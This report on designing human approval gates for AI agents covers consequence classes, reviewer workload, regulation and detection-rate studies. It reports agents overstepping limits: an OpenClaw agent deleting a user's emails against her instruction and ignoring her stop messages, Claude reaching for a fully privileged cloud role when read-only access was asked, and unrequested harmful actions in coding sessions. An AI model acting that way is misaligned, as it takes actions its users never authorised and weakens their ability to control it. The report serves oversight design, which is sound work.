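# Human approval gates for AI agents: sorting actions by consequence, presenting evidence and limiting reviewer workload

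## What an approval gate is and what makes one meaningful

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads the task and takes an action by calling a tool, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment. The model then reads the result and picks the next step. A person can ignore a wrong answer from a chatbot, but a wrong payment has left the account by the time anyone reads about it.

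An approval gate is a point where the software holds an action until a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses it. The reviewer may be the agent's user, an operator who runs the system, or an employee whose only job is reviewing requests. A request is a single action or plan that the software presents for a decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends gates for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything a user wants to decide personally. It also states that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Much of the difficulty in designing gates comes from that limit, because a reviewer can examine only so many requests and the log records the same click on "allow" whether or not the reviewer examined anything.

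The running example in this report is an invented retailer, and its figures are illustrative. Its customer-service agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, which the retailer sorts into five consequence classes. It treats the actions in each class alike because they have similar possible harm and a similar chance of that harm being undone. Class A holds 700 look-ups and drafts. Class B holds 200 internal changes that staff can undo, such as a new label on a support ticket. Class C holds 80 actions that affect one customer and are hard to undo, with losses of up to £200. Class D holds 18 large or irreversible actions, and class E holds 2 that the retailer never allows.

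### From proposal to record

Suppose a customer writes that a £140 coat arrived torn. The agent looks up the order and proposes a refund, a class C action. The proposal is a structured call that specifies the refund tool, the order number, the amount and the card to be refunded. Software between the agent and the payment system receives the call, finds that refunds need approval, and stores the call without passing it on. The reviewer then sees the request, together with the order, the customer's photograph and any earlier refunds, and approves or refuses it.

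If the reviewer approves the call, the layer sends it to the payment system exactly as the reviewer saw it. If the agent changes the amount to £240 in the meantime, that is a new request, and the old approval does not cover it. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can write to the customer or propose something else. Either way, the software records the call, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's name, the time and the outcome. In the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found roughly this sequence in products from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain. The agent pauses, a person gets structured information, and work resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

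"Human oversight" is a broader term, and it includes several arrangements that don't hold actions back. Under live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Under review afterwards, a person checks finished actions, singly or in batches, and corrects what can still be corrected. With notifications, a person only learns that an action has happened. A gate differs from all of these because the action doesn't go ahead until someone approves it. If the retailer's reviewer goes to lunch, a gated refund waits, whereas under live monitoring it is paid. One product can combine a gate with live monitoring. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and also had a "watch mode", which required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

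### Why the software has to enforce the gate

Telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with her email. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she told it to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening she typed four messages, first asking what it was doing and finally ordering it in capitals to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

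Yue's explanation was "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills that window, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture at lower quality. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, and she said the instruction was lost in the process.

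Some of this rests on thin evidence. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch said it could not independently verify what had happened. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* also quotes an exchange that seems to conflict with the idea that the instruction was lost. When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because her question restated the rule and a model can easily agree with what it has just read. The dispute hardly matters for the design of a gate, because on either account her instruction was text for the model to follow, and no software between the model and the mailbox checked whether she had agreed to anything.

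In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) cites the incident for the same point and adds that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running. Yan also built the kind of layer that was missing, a proxy between an agent and its tools. The proxy labels each tool by what it can do, such as spend, send or delete. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the user's rule for that label and forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. It also asks the user if no rule exists or the labelling fails. A proxy like this can hold calls deterministically even though a language model labels the tools. But the model gets some labels wrong, so Yan does not consider the labelling reliable enough to act as a security boundary on its own.

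For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends preferring system-level safeguards with fixed logic over instructions in a prompt. With read-only access to the mailbox, OpenClaw could have suggested deletions but not carried them out. IMDA also recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor is reachable.

The fixes people proposed to Yue differ a good deal by this standard. The agent wrote her rule into a memory file, which according to Tom's Hardware survives compaction, but the model may still not follow it. Readers also told her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they were right, she had a working way to stop the agent but didn't know the word for it. Bengio and colleagues describe frameworks that put the power to interrupt in hard-coded privileges outside the agent's reasoning. It belongs there, but a frightened user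 also has to be able to find it.

A gate must also cover every way an agent can produce the same effect. The screenshots that Willison describes show the agent using terminal commands, so a gate on a mail program's delete button would not have paused any deletions.

### Five conditions for a real decision

Enforcement guarantees that a person answers before the action happens, but not that the answer reflects any judgment. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. For the decision to be meaningful, the reviewer needs relevant evidence, enough time, the competence to use both, and authority to refuse without penalty, and the refusal has to take effect. Meeting some of these conditions does not make up for missing another, as the retailer's case shows.

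A reviewer needs evidence beyond the agent's own account. The request for the coat refund shows the amount and the agent's statement that the coat arrived torn. The customer's photograph shows a different coat, but the reviewer never sees it. The reviewer can only judge whether the agent's account is plausible, which is a weak check because language models are very good at writing plausible accounts.

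A reviewer who has the photograph may still lack the time to check it. Classes C and D together produce 98 requests a day. If a supervisor has half an hour for them between other duties, each gets about 18 seconds, which is hardly enough to open the order. People in that position tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Repetition makes this worse through habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt they see again and again.

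A reviewer who has all the evidence and enough time can still lack the competence to judge an action. For example, a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, and the agent proposes to delete her account. The supervisor reads everything and approves the deletion, unaware that the firm has to keep the records of an open fraud claim. IMDA gives the example of people who let an agent write code for them but may not have the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust.

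Reviewers can have the authority to refuse an action on paper but not in practice. If a manager ranks them by how many cases they clear in an hour and requires a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals, they soon learn not to refuse. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions, reviewers could have to write a justification before approving *or* rejecting. It is worth applying the requirement to both decisions, because requiring a justification only for refusals slightly penalizes reviewers for refusing.

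Last, a refusal may achieve nothing. The refund may have gone out when the agent proposed it, so clicking "refuse" only opens a complaint. Or the refund is blocked, but the agent sends the customer a £140 voucher through a tool that has no gate. An engineer can test for this in an afternoon by refusing dummy requests and checking what the other systems did. The remaining conditions depend on staffing, training and management, and any of them can lapse without a change to the software.

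### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, which must be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14* page, text consolidated as at 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

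None of this creates a general duty to install approval gates. A person who watches the system and has a stop button may be enough. The Act comes closest to requiring a gate in its rule on remote biometric identification, which says that, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products. A retailer's refund agent probably falls into neither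 group.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can therefore avoid the article by putting a person into the process, and regulators' guidance is largely about when that person's involvement counts. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data-protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that oversight must be more than a token gesture. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must carry out the oversight and consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*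 (2023) that reviewers should not simply apply a recommendation as a matter of routine. Closing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud might count as a significant effect, but a £140 refund rarely would.

IMDA's framework is the only one of these texts that deals specifically with agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework is non-binding guidance, which perhaps explains why it can be so much more concrete than the others.

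| Condition | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Guidance on GDPR Article 22 | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Overseers can interpret the output and know the system's limits | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Short, clear requests that state the risk; no long logs or raw data |
| Enough time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum; very short response times count as a warning sign |
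| Competence | Competence and training | Competence to change the decision | Domain expertise, plus training in how agents fail |
| Authority to refuse | Authority, and the ability to override | Authority to change the decision | Approve, reject or edit; no stated protection for those who refuse |
| Refusal takes effect | Override and stop function | Reviewer can actually change the outcome | System-level safeguards; refusal by default when approval fails |

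None of these texts sets a minimum review time. A deployer could give its reviewers 18 seconds a case without breaching any stated figure, although a regulator applying the GDPR guidance might well call the result a token gesture. The texts also don't protect reviewers from penalty. They refer to authority, but a reviewer whose pay depends on throughput could have formal authority and still lose pay by taking the time to use it.

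*Automation bias in the AI Act* identifies a further weakness in the Act. The Act makes the provider that builds the system responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. Design and working context also cause the bias, and the article concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not deal with them adequately. In the retailer's case, the software vendor could print a warning on every request but could not shorten the queue.

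### Two objections to relying on a reviewer

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind help at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting and correcting wrong recommendations. He also argued that the policies make it look as if someone has dealt with the risk, so agencies adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits, and vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm. If he is right, a weak safeguard can be worse than none. Spatola's research suggests that the problem could get worse over time. Systems that gave people direct answers encouraged reliance, and people who had come to rely on them became less able to notice even obvious errors later.

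Green's argument may apply less to agent requests because Green studied government algorithms, many of which advise officials on hard predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An official cannot look up the right answer. Many agent requests depend on facts that a reviewer can check now, such as whether the order exists or whether the coat in the photograph is torn. That should make the reviewer's task easier, though detection rates must be measured to determine how much easier. Some requests still depend on a prediction, such as a request to close an account for suspected fraud.

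Green's own proposal also allows for gates. He would require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm, show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption. A company has no electorate to consult, but it can test a gate before relying on it. I think the evidence suggests that a gate's value depends mainly on what the organisation does because of it. If the retailer would have let its agent handle classes C and D anyway, a reviewer who stops some of the bad actions makes things better. If it hands over class D only because a person will approve each action, the gate has to be good enough to justify the extra risk, and the retailer has no reason to think an untested gate is.

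Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. An approval gate could make it very easy to blame the reviewer, since it records who approved each action and when. Yue's case slightly resembles this pattern, since she called it her own "rookie mistake" when her agent deleted mail she had told it to leave alone.

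Removing the reviewer would not settle who is responsible, however. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on the Yue incident. She worries about the opposite problem, in which a company blames the algorithm and nobody is held responsible. A customer whose account is wrongly closed is better off if a person had to make the decision.

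The better reply to Elish is to divide responsibility according to control. IMDA asks organisations to allocate responsibility clearly among their own staff and outside vendors before deploying an agent. At the retailer, the reviewer would answer for allowing a refund when the photograph on the screen showed the wrong coat. The manager who allowed 18 seconds a request would answer for the hurried approvals. If the screen had no photograph, its designer would answer for the omission. This is only possible if the record includes the evidence shown on the screen and how much time the reviewer had to examine it, as well as the reviewer's name and decision.

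## How often reviewers catch a bad action

The detection rate is the share of bad actions that a reviewer or automated check stops. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions stopped by mistake. Measuring these rates requires knowing which actions were bad, and a gate's log doesn't show that. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate.

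### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before acting, and the developer allows or refuses the action. Since August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans have used automated review by default, in which a second model checks actions and allows or blocks them without first asking a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change, including a direct comparison with human reviewers.

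Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

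The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also found that automated review stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that automated review allowed. Subtracting those 6 from the 143 commands that testers stopped leaves 137 that both stopped. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

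| | Automated review stopped it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding this kind of human review to the automated check would increase the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Every tester had to answer prompts for a whole session to stop those six additional commands. If each tester answered 30 prompts, an invented figure, that would be over 5,000 prompts for each additional command stopped. Adding the automated check to human review would stop 800 more commands than human review alone.

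Adding the testers helped even less than their 13.6% catch rate would suggest. At that rate, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, but they stopped only 6, or about 5%. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but some commands were probably harder than others for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

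The table describes people who answer a stream of mostly routine prompts while doing something else. Reviewing only the few requests that an automated check flags as doubtful is a different job, and Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people do it.

### How far the result applies

Because the sample is so large, the true rate for testers like these, under the same conditions, is probably between 12% and 16%. It is much less clear whether other reviewers would do as badly. People did better in Yan's study, for example, which simulated a day of everyday agent actions.

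Anthropic sells the automated check, commissioned the study and published the result in a product announcement. The numbers may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 13.6% as settled.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer knows which folders matter and has something to lose, whereas a tester could reasonably assume nothing in a test environment would do real damage. Both differences probably made the testers less careful than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

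Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show how much testers differed in their ability to catch one. Everyone may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance, or a few testers may have been able to stop almost anything and the rest almost nothing. In the second case, an employer could do much better by choosing reviewers well. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because the two figures come from different testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so part of the fall may come from differences between people rather than from answering 50 prompts.

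The comparison also gives no false rejection rate for either side. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one for a previous version of the automated check. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of the acceptable actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach (actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

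Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people do catch some real overreach. The post describes moving to the automated check as "arguably a regression" for a user who checks every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

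Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that was serious enough to affect a production system and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for automated review. But users chose their own mode. If developers who work on production systems prefer to approve actions by hand, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, sessions with manual approval would contain such actions more often even if both modes worked equally well.

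### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this to suggest that many of them approve by reflex. The other evidence makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 1 request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and a reviewer who approves without reading approves 100%.

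The approval rate depends on the share of requests that are bad (b), the detection rate (d) and the false rejection rate (f).

approval rate = 1 − (b × d) − ((1 − b) × f)

Suppose again that 1 request in 100 is bad. A reviewer could approve 97% of requests either by stopping every bad one and wrongly refusing about 2% of the acceptable ones, or by stopping none of the bad ones and wrongly refusing about 3% of the acceptable ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer catches bad requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which helps a little because it shows that they don't approve everything.

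The retailer would have the same trouble interpreting its own log. It gates 98 requests a day, or 2,940 in 30 days. Suppose one request a day is bad. A perfect reviewer would stop all 30 bad requests and approve 99.0% of the total. A reviewer with the testers' detection rate would stop about 4, let 26 through and approve 99.9%. The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a manager who saw only those rates would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart, and a handful of mistaken refusals would be enough to hide the difference.

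### Prompts that never appear

An approval rate counts only the prompts that people see, and many users have reduced that number. One way they do this is with standing rules, which set in advance whether every action of a given kind is allowed, refused or sent to the user for approval. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

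Such a rule can be sensible if it covers, say, a tool that only formats code, but many rules are far broader. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The latter gives almost as much freedom, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly every user with a rule has a very broad one, or only of users who wrote rules, in which case about half do.

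Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off at least some prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and bad actions are spread evenly across sessions, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake stops only three-quarters of the bad actions.

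*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The study concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. If so, adding prompts may reduce the number of actions that users review.

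### What developers say about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and other outside services.

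In the survey, developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 (67%) of the other 97, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers can go back to code on the screen, but to judge an approval request they have to predict something that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code. Developers who looked at line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review, perhaps because the lists gave them something concrete to check.

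Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that these developers may watch the agent as it works and rely less on the approval prompts.

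The survey measures reported habits, but not how many bad actions got through. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance may be reasonable. The survey does help interpret the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse. The developers stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%), so some refusals are probably unrelated to danger.

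Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

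Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, which seems inconsistent with half of users saying they read commands carefully. The testers and users are different people, and users may overstate their care. Someone can also read a whole command and still not realise what it will do.

### Four reasons why people miss bad requests

Anthropic's experiment measured how often people failed to catch bad actions but didn't separate the causes. Research from security, visual search and medicine points to habituation, the rarity of bad requests and automation bias. Divided attention may also contribute, but the evidence for it is weaker.

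*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that measured habituation to repeated warnings. Every weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store built by the researchers. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 always saw the same warning design. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end.

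Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation doesn't require many prompts. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so risky apps weren't rare. A reviewer of agent actions usually has many more prompts to answer, and far fewer of them are bad.

Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are searching for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1 trial in 100 did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, part of the reason is that searchers who almost always answer that nothing is there begin to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have found the target. A reviewer who almost always clicks "allow" may well do the same, although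 reading a request is a different task from searching an image.

If reviewers miss a larger share of bad actions when bad actions are rare, they would become less useful as agents improve. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 trials with 500 targets, and 3 in 1,000 trials with 10. Fewer targets are missed in total, so improving the agent still makes it safer. But the share missed rises from 7% to 30%, so a company that keeps the gate to catch rare disasters is relying on reviewers in the conditions where they miss the largest share.

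Automation bias affects even people with every reason to check a machine's advice. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the average covers all six cases, the loss on the three with bad advice was probably much larger than the overall gap.

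An agent's request also contains this kind of advice. When the retailer's agent proposes the refund for the torn coat, the reviewer sees the agent's conclusion before looking at the photograph.

The survey by Wu and colleagues offers only correlations on divided attention. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (correlation 0.24). So were those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (0.22). Both correlations are weak and concern approval of code, not actions. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who has approved code without understanding it may then find the agent harder to follow.

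Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. Anthropic's testers were also busy, with a coding task to finish when each prompt arrived. Anthropic had no comparison group that only reviewed actions, so its experiment can't show how much of the 86% miss rate came from the interruption.

### What training can change and what needs a different design

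Training and experience seem likely to reduce only one of the four, automation bias, and they still leave much of it in place. All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, yet they still followed bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did help. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so the figures don't carry over directly to everyday practice, but they suggest that a reviewer who knows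 the subject well is harder to mislead. The retailer would have good reason to send fraud cases to someone who has worked on fraud.

Changing what reviewers see on screen can add to the benefit of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a change with 72 trained doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who saw only the recommendation. However, the traffic light is also a machine's output, so a green light on a bad request could mislead a reviewer just as the original advice could.

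Better instruction looks much less promising against habituation. Vance and colleagues required students to pass a quiz on which permissions were risky before they could use the app store. The students followed the rule less and less over time, yet at the end they still rated those permissions as very worrying, at about 6 on a scale of 7.

A warning that kept changing its appearance helped. The 47 students who saw it also turned down 87% of the risky apps at first, and after three weeks they were still turning down 76%. Both groups installed apps from the same store under the same rules, so the 21-point gap at the end must come from the warning's design. Attention also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, but less so when the warnings look different or need a different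 kind of response. The retailer's requests to approve large refunds should therefore not appear in the same box, with the same button, as a reminder to update the software.

Rare targets are the hardest of the four to address. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss them. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including searching in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Detection rose only when the usual stretches without feedback were interrupted by bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also raised false alarms. A company could call them training, but they have to be part of the daily work, so the approval system has to be designed to include them.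 Since forcing slower answers didn't raise detection, locking the "allow" button for ten seconds may not help either, because a reviewer can spend the ten seconds waiting.

The obvious remedy for divided attention is to change the working arrangements. The retailer could move the 98 daily requests from a supervisor who fits them in between other duties to someone who reviews them at a set time, without other tasks. A developer using a coding agent can't separate reviewing from other work so easily, because the requests arrive in the middle of that work.

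## Sorting actions by consequence

If fewer requests reach the retailer's reviewer, each one can get more time, but this makes the gate safer only if the actions that no longer wait for approval can't do much harm. So before the agent starts, someone has to work out what each of its actions could do.

### From a list of tools to a set of classes

The first step is to list every action that the agent's tools and login credentials permit, which is usually more than the agent is supposed to do. The retailer's refund tool is meant for customers with torn coats, but if it accepts any amount and any card, it also permits a £5,000 refund to a stranger. Anthropic gives an example from inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it. A list of intended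 actions would not have included that role.

The second step is to describe the worst plausible effect of each action in a sentence or two. An effect is plausible if an ordinary mistake could cause it, such as choosing the wrong customer, typing an extra zero, or running a search that matches every record instead of one. Without that limit, almost any action could lead to disaster through a long enough chain of coincidences. The retailer writes that a wrong ticket label could leave a complaint with the wrong team for two days, and that deleting an account could permanently erase the records of an open fraud claim.

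The retailer then scores each effect from 0 (nothing to correct) to 3 (severe) on six dimensions. The scale and the examples are illustrative.

| Dimension | Test question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Who can undo the effect, at what cost and until when? | Staff remove a wrong label in seconds | Nobody can restore an erased account |
| Size of loss | What would the mistake cost if nobody corrected it? | A few minutes of staff time | £5,000 on the wrong card |
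| People affected | How many people could one call reach? | One employee | Everyone on the mailing list |
| Effects outside the organisation | Does money, a message or data leave the systems the retailer controls? | An internal note | A public announcement |
| Sensitivity of data | What harm could the data do in the wrong hands? | The delivery date of a coat | A customer's bank details |
| Time until noticed | Who would notice the error, and when? | An employee, the same day | An auditor, next year |

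It helps to compare how long an action can be reversed with how long an error takes to come to light. Suppose the retailer can cancel a refund until a payment run at midnight. A customer who gets £40 too little will probably complain within the week, and one who gets £40 too much may never mention it. Neither is likely to alert the retailer before midnight, so the power to cancel is of very little use.

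The highest of the six scores decides the class. An action whose highest score is 0 goes into class A, 1 into B, 2 into C and 3 into D. The retailer reserves class E for actions it would refuse regardless of their scores or the agent's reason. Averaging the scores would hide some of the worst effects. If the agent emails one customer another customer's home address, the mistake might score 3 for reversibility and data sensitivity, 2 for effects outside the organisation and 1 for everything else, which averages 1.8. A mistake that scored 2 on every dimension would rank higher, although the retailer could still put it right.

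Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use a simpler scheme that classifies actions only by reversibility and impact. This is quicker, but "impact" then has to cover money, people and data at once, and two people who score it may have different things in mind. Huang and Zhou also warn that classes can be so coarse that the gate blocks safe actions, or so fine that the classification becomes a burden to maintain. In medicine, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many severity levels drug warnings should have, or what to call them. An organisation can merge two classes if it would handle them the same way.

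No list of scored actions stays complete. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent discover new tools while it is running. Yan points out that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully describe its effects. The retailer therefore needs a rule for anything unscored, and the safest is to treat it as class D until someone scores it. The rule should also cover changes to familiar tools. If a supplier adds an option to the label tool that emails the customer, creating a label is no longer an internal change.

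### Why likelihood gets its own score

Risk assessments often multiply the chance of a mistake by its cost, which can hide how severe the mistake would be. Suppose one action has a 1 in 2 chance of wasting £20 and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £100,000. The expected loss is £10 in both cases, but the retailer can absorb a £20 loss while it fixes the agent, whereas a £100,000 loss is serious enough to justify a gate.

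Likelihood is also much harder to know than consequence. On the day it installs the tool, the retailer can tell what a £5,000 refund would cost, but it has to watch the agent work to estimate how often the agent gets such refunds wrong. At 18 class D actions a day, observing 300 takes about 17 days. Even if all 300 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, or roughly one bad class D action every five or six days.

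The likelihood of an error and its consequences also change at different times. A new version of the underlying model can change the likelihood of error for every tool at once, while the cost of a wrong refund stays the same. If an action's class depended on both, a few months with few errors could move the most dangerous actions into a class with weaker controls.

When Anthropic graded real sessions, it scored harm on a separate scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Such a scale also works for new cases, because deleting a row is equally harmful whether the agent does it once a year or once an hour. Likelihood still matters when the organisation chooses a control for each class.

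### One tool, several classes

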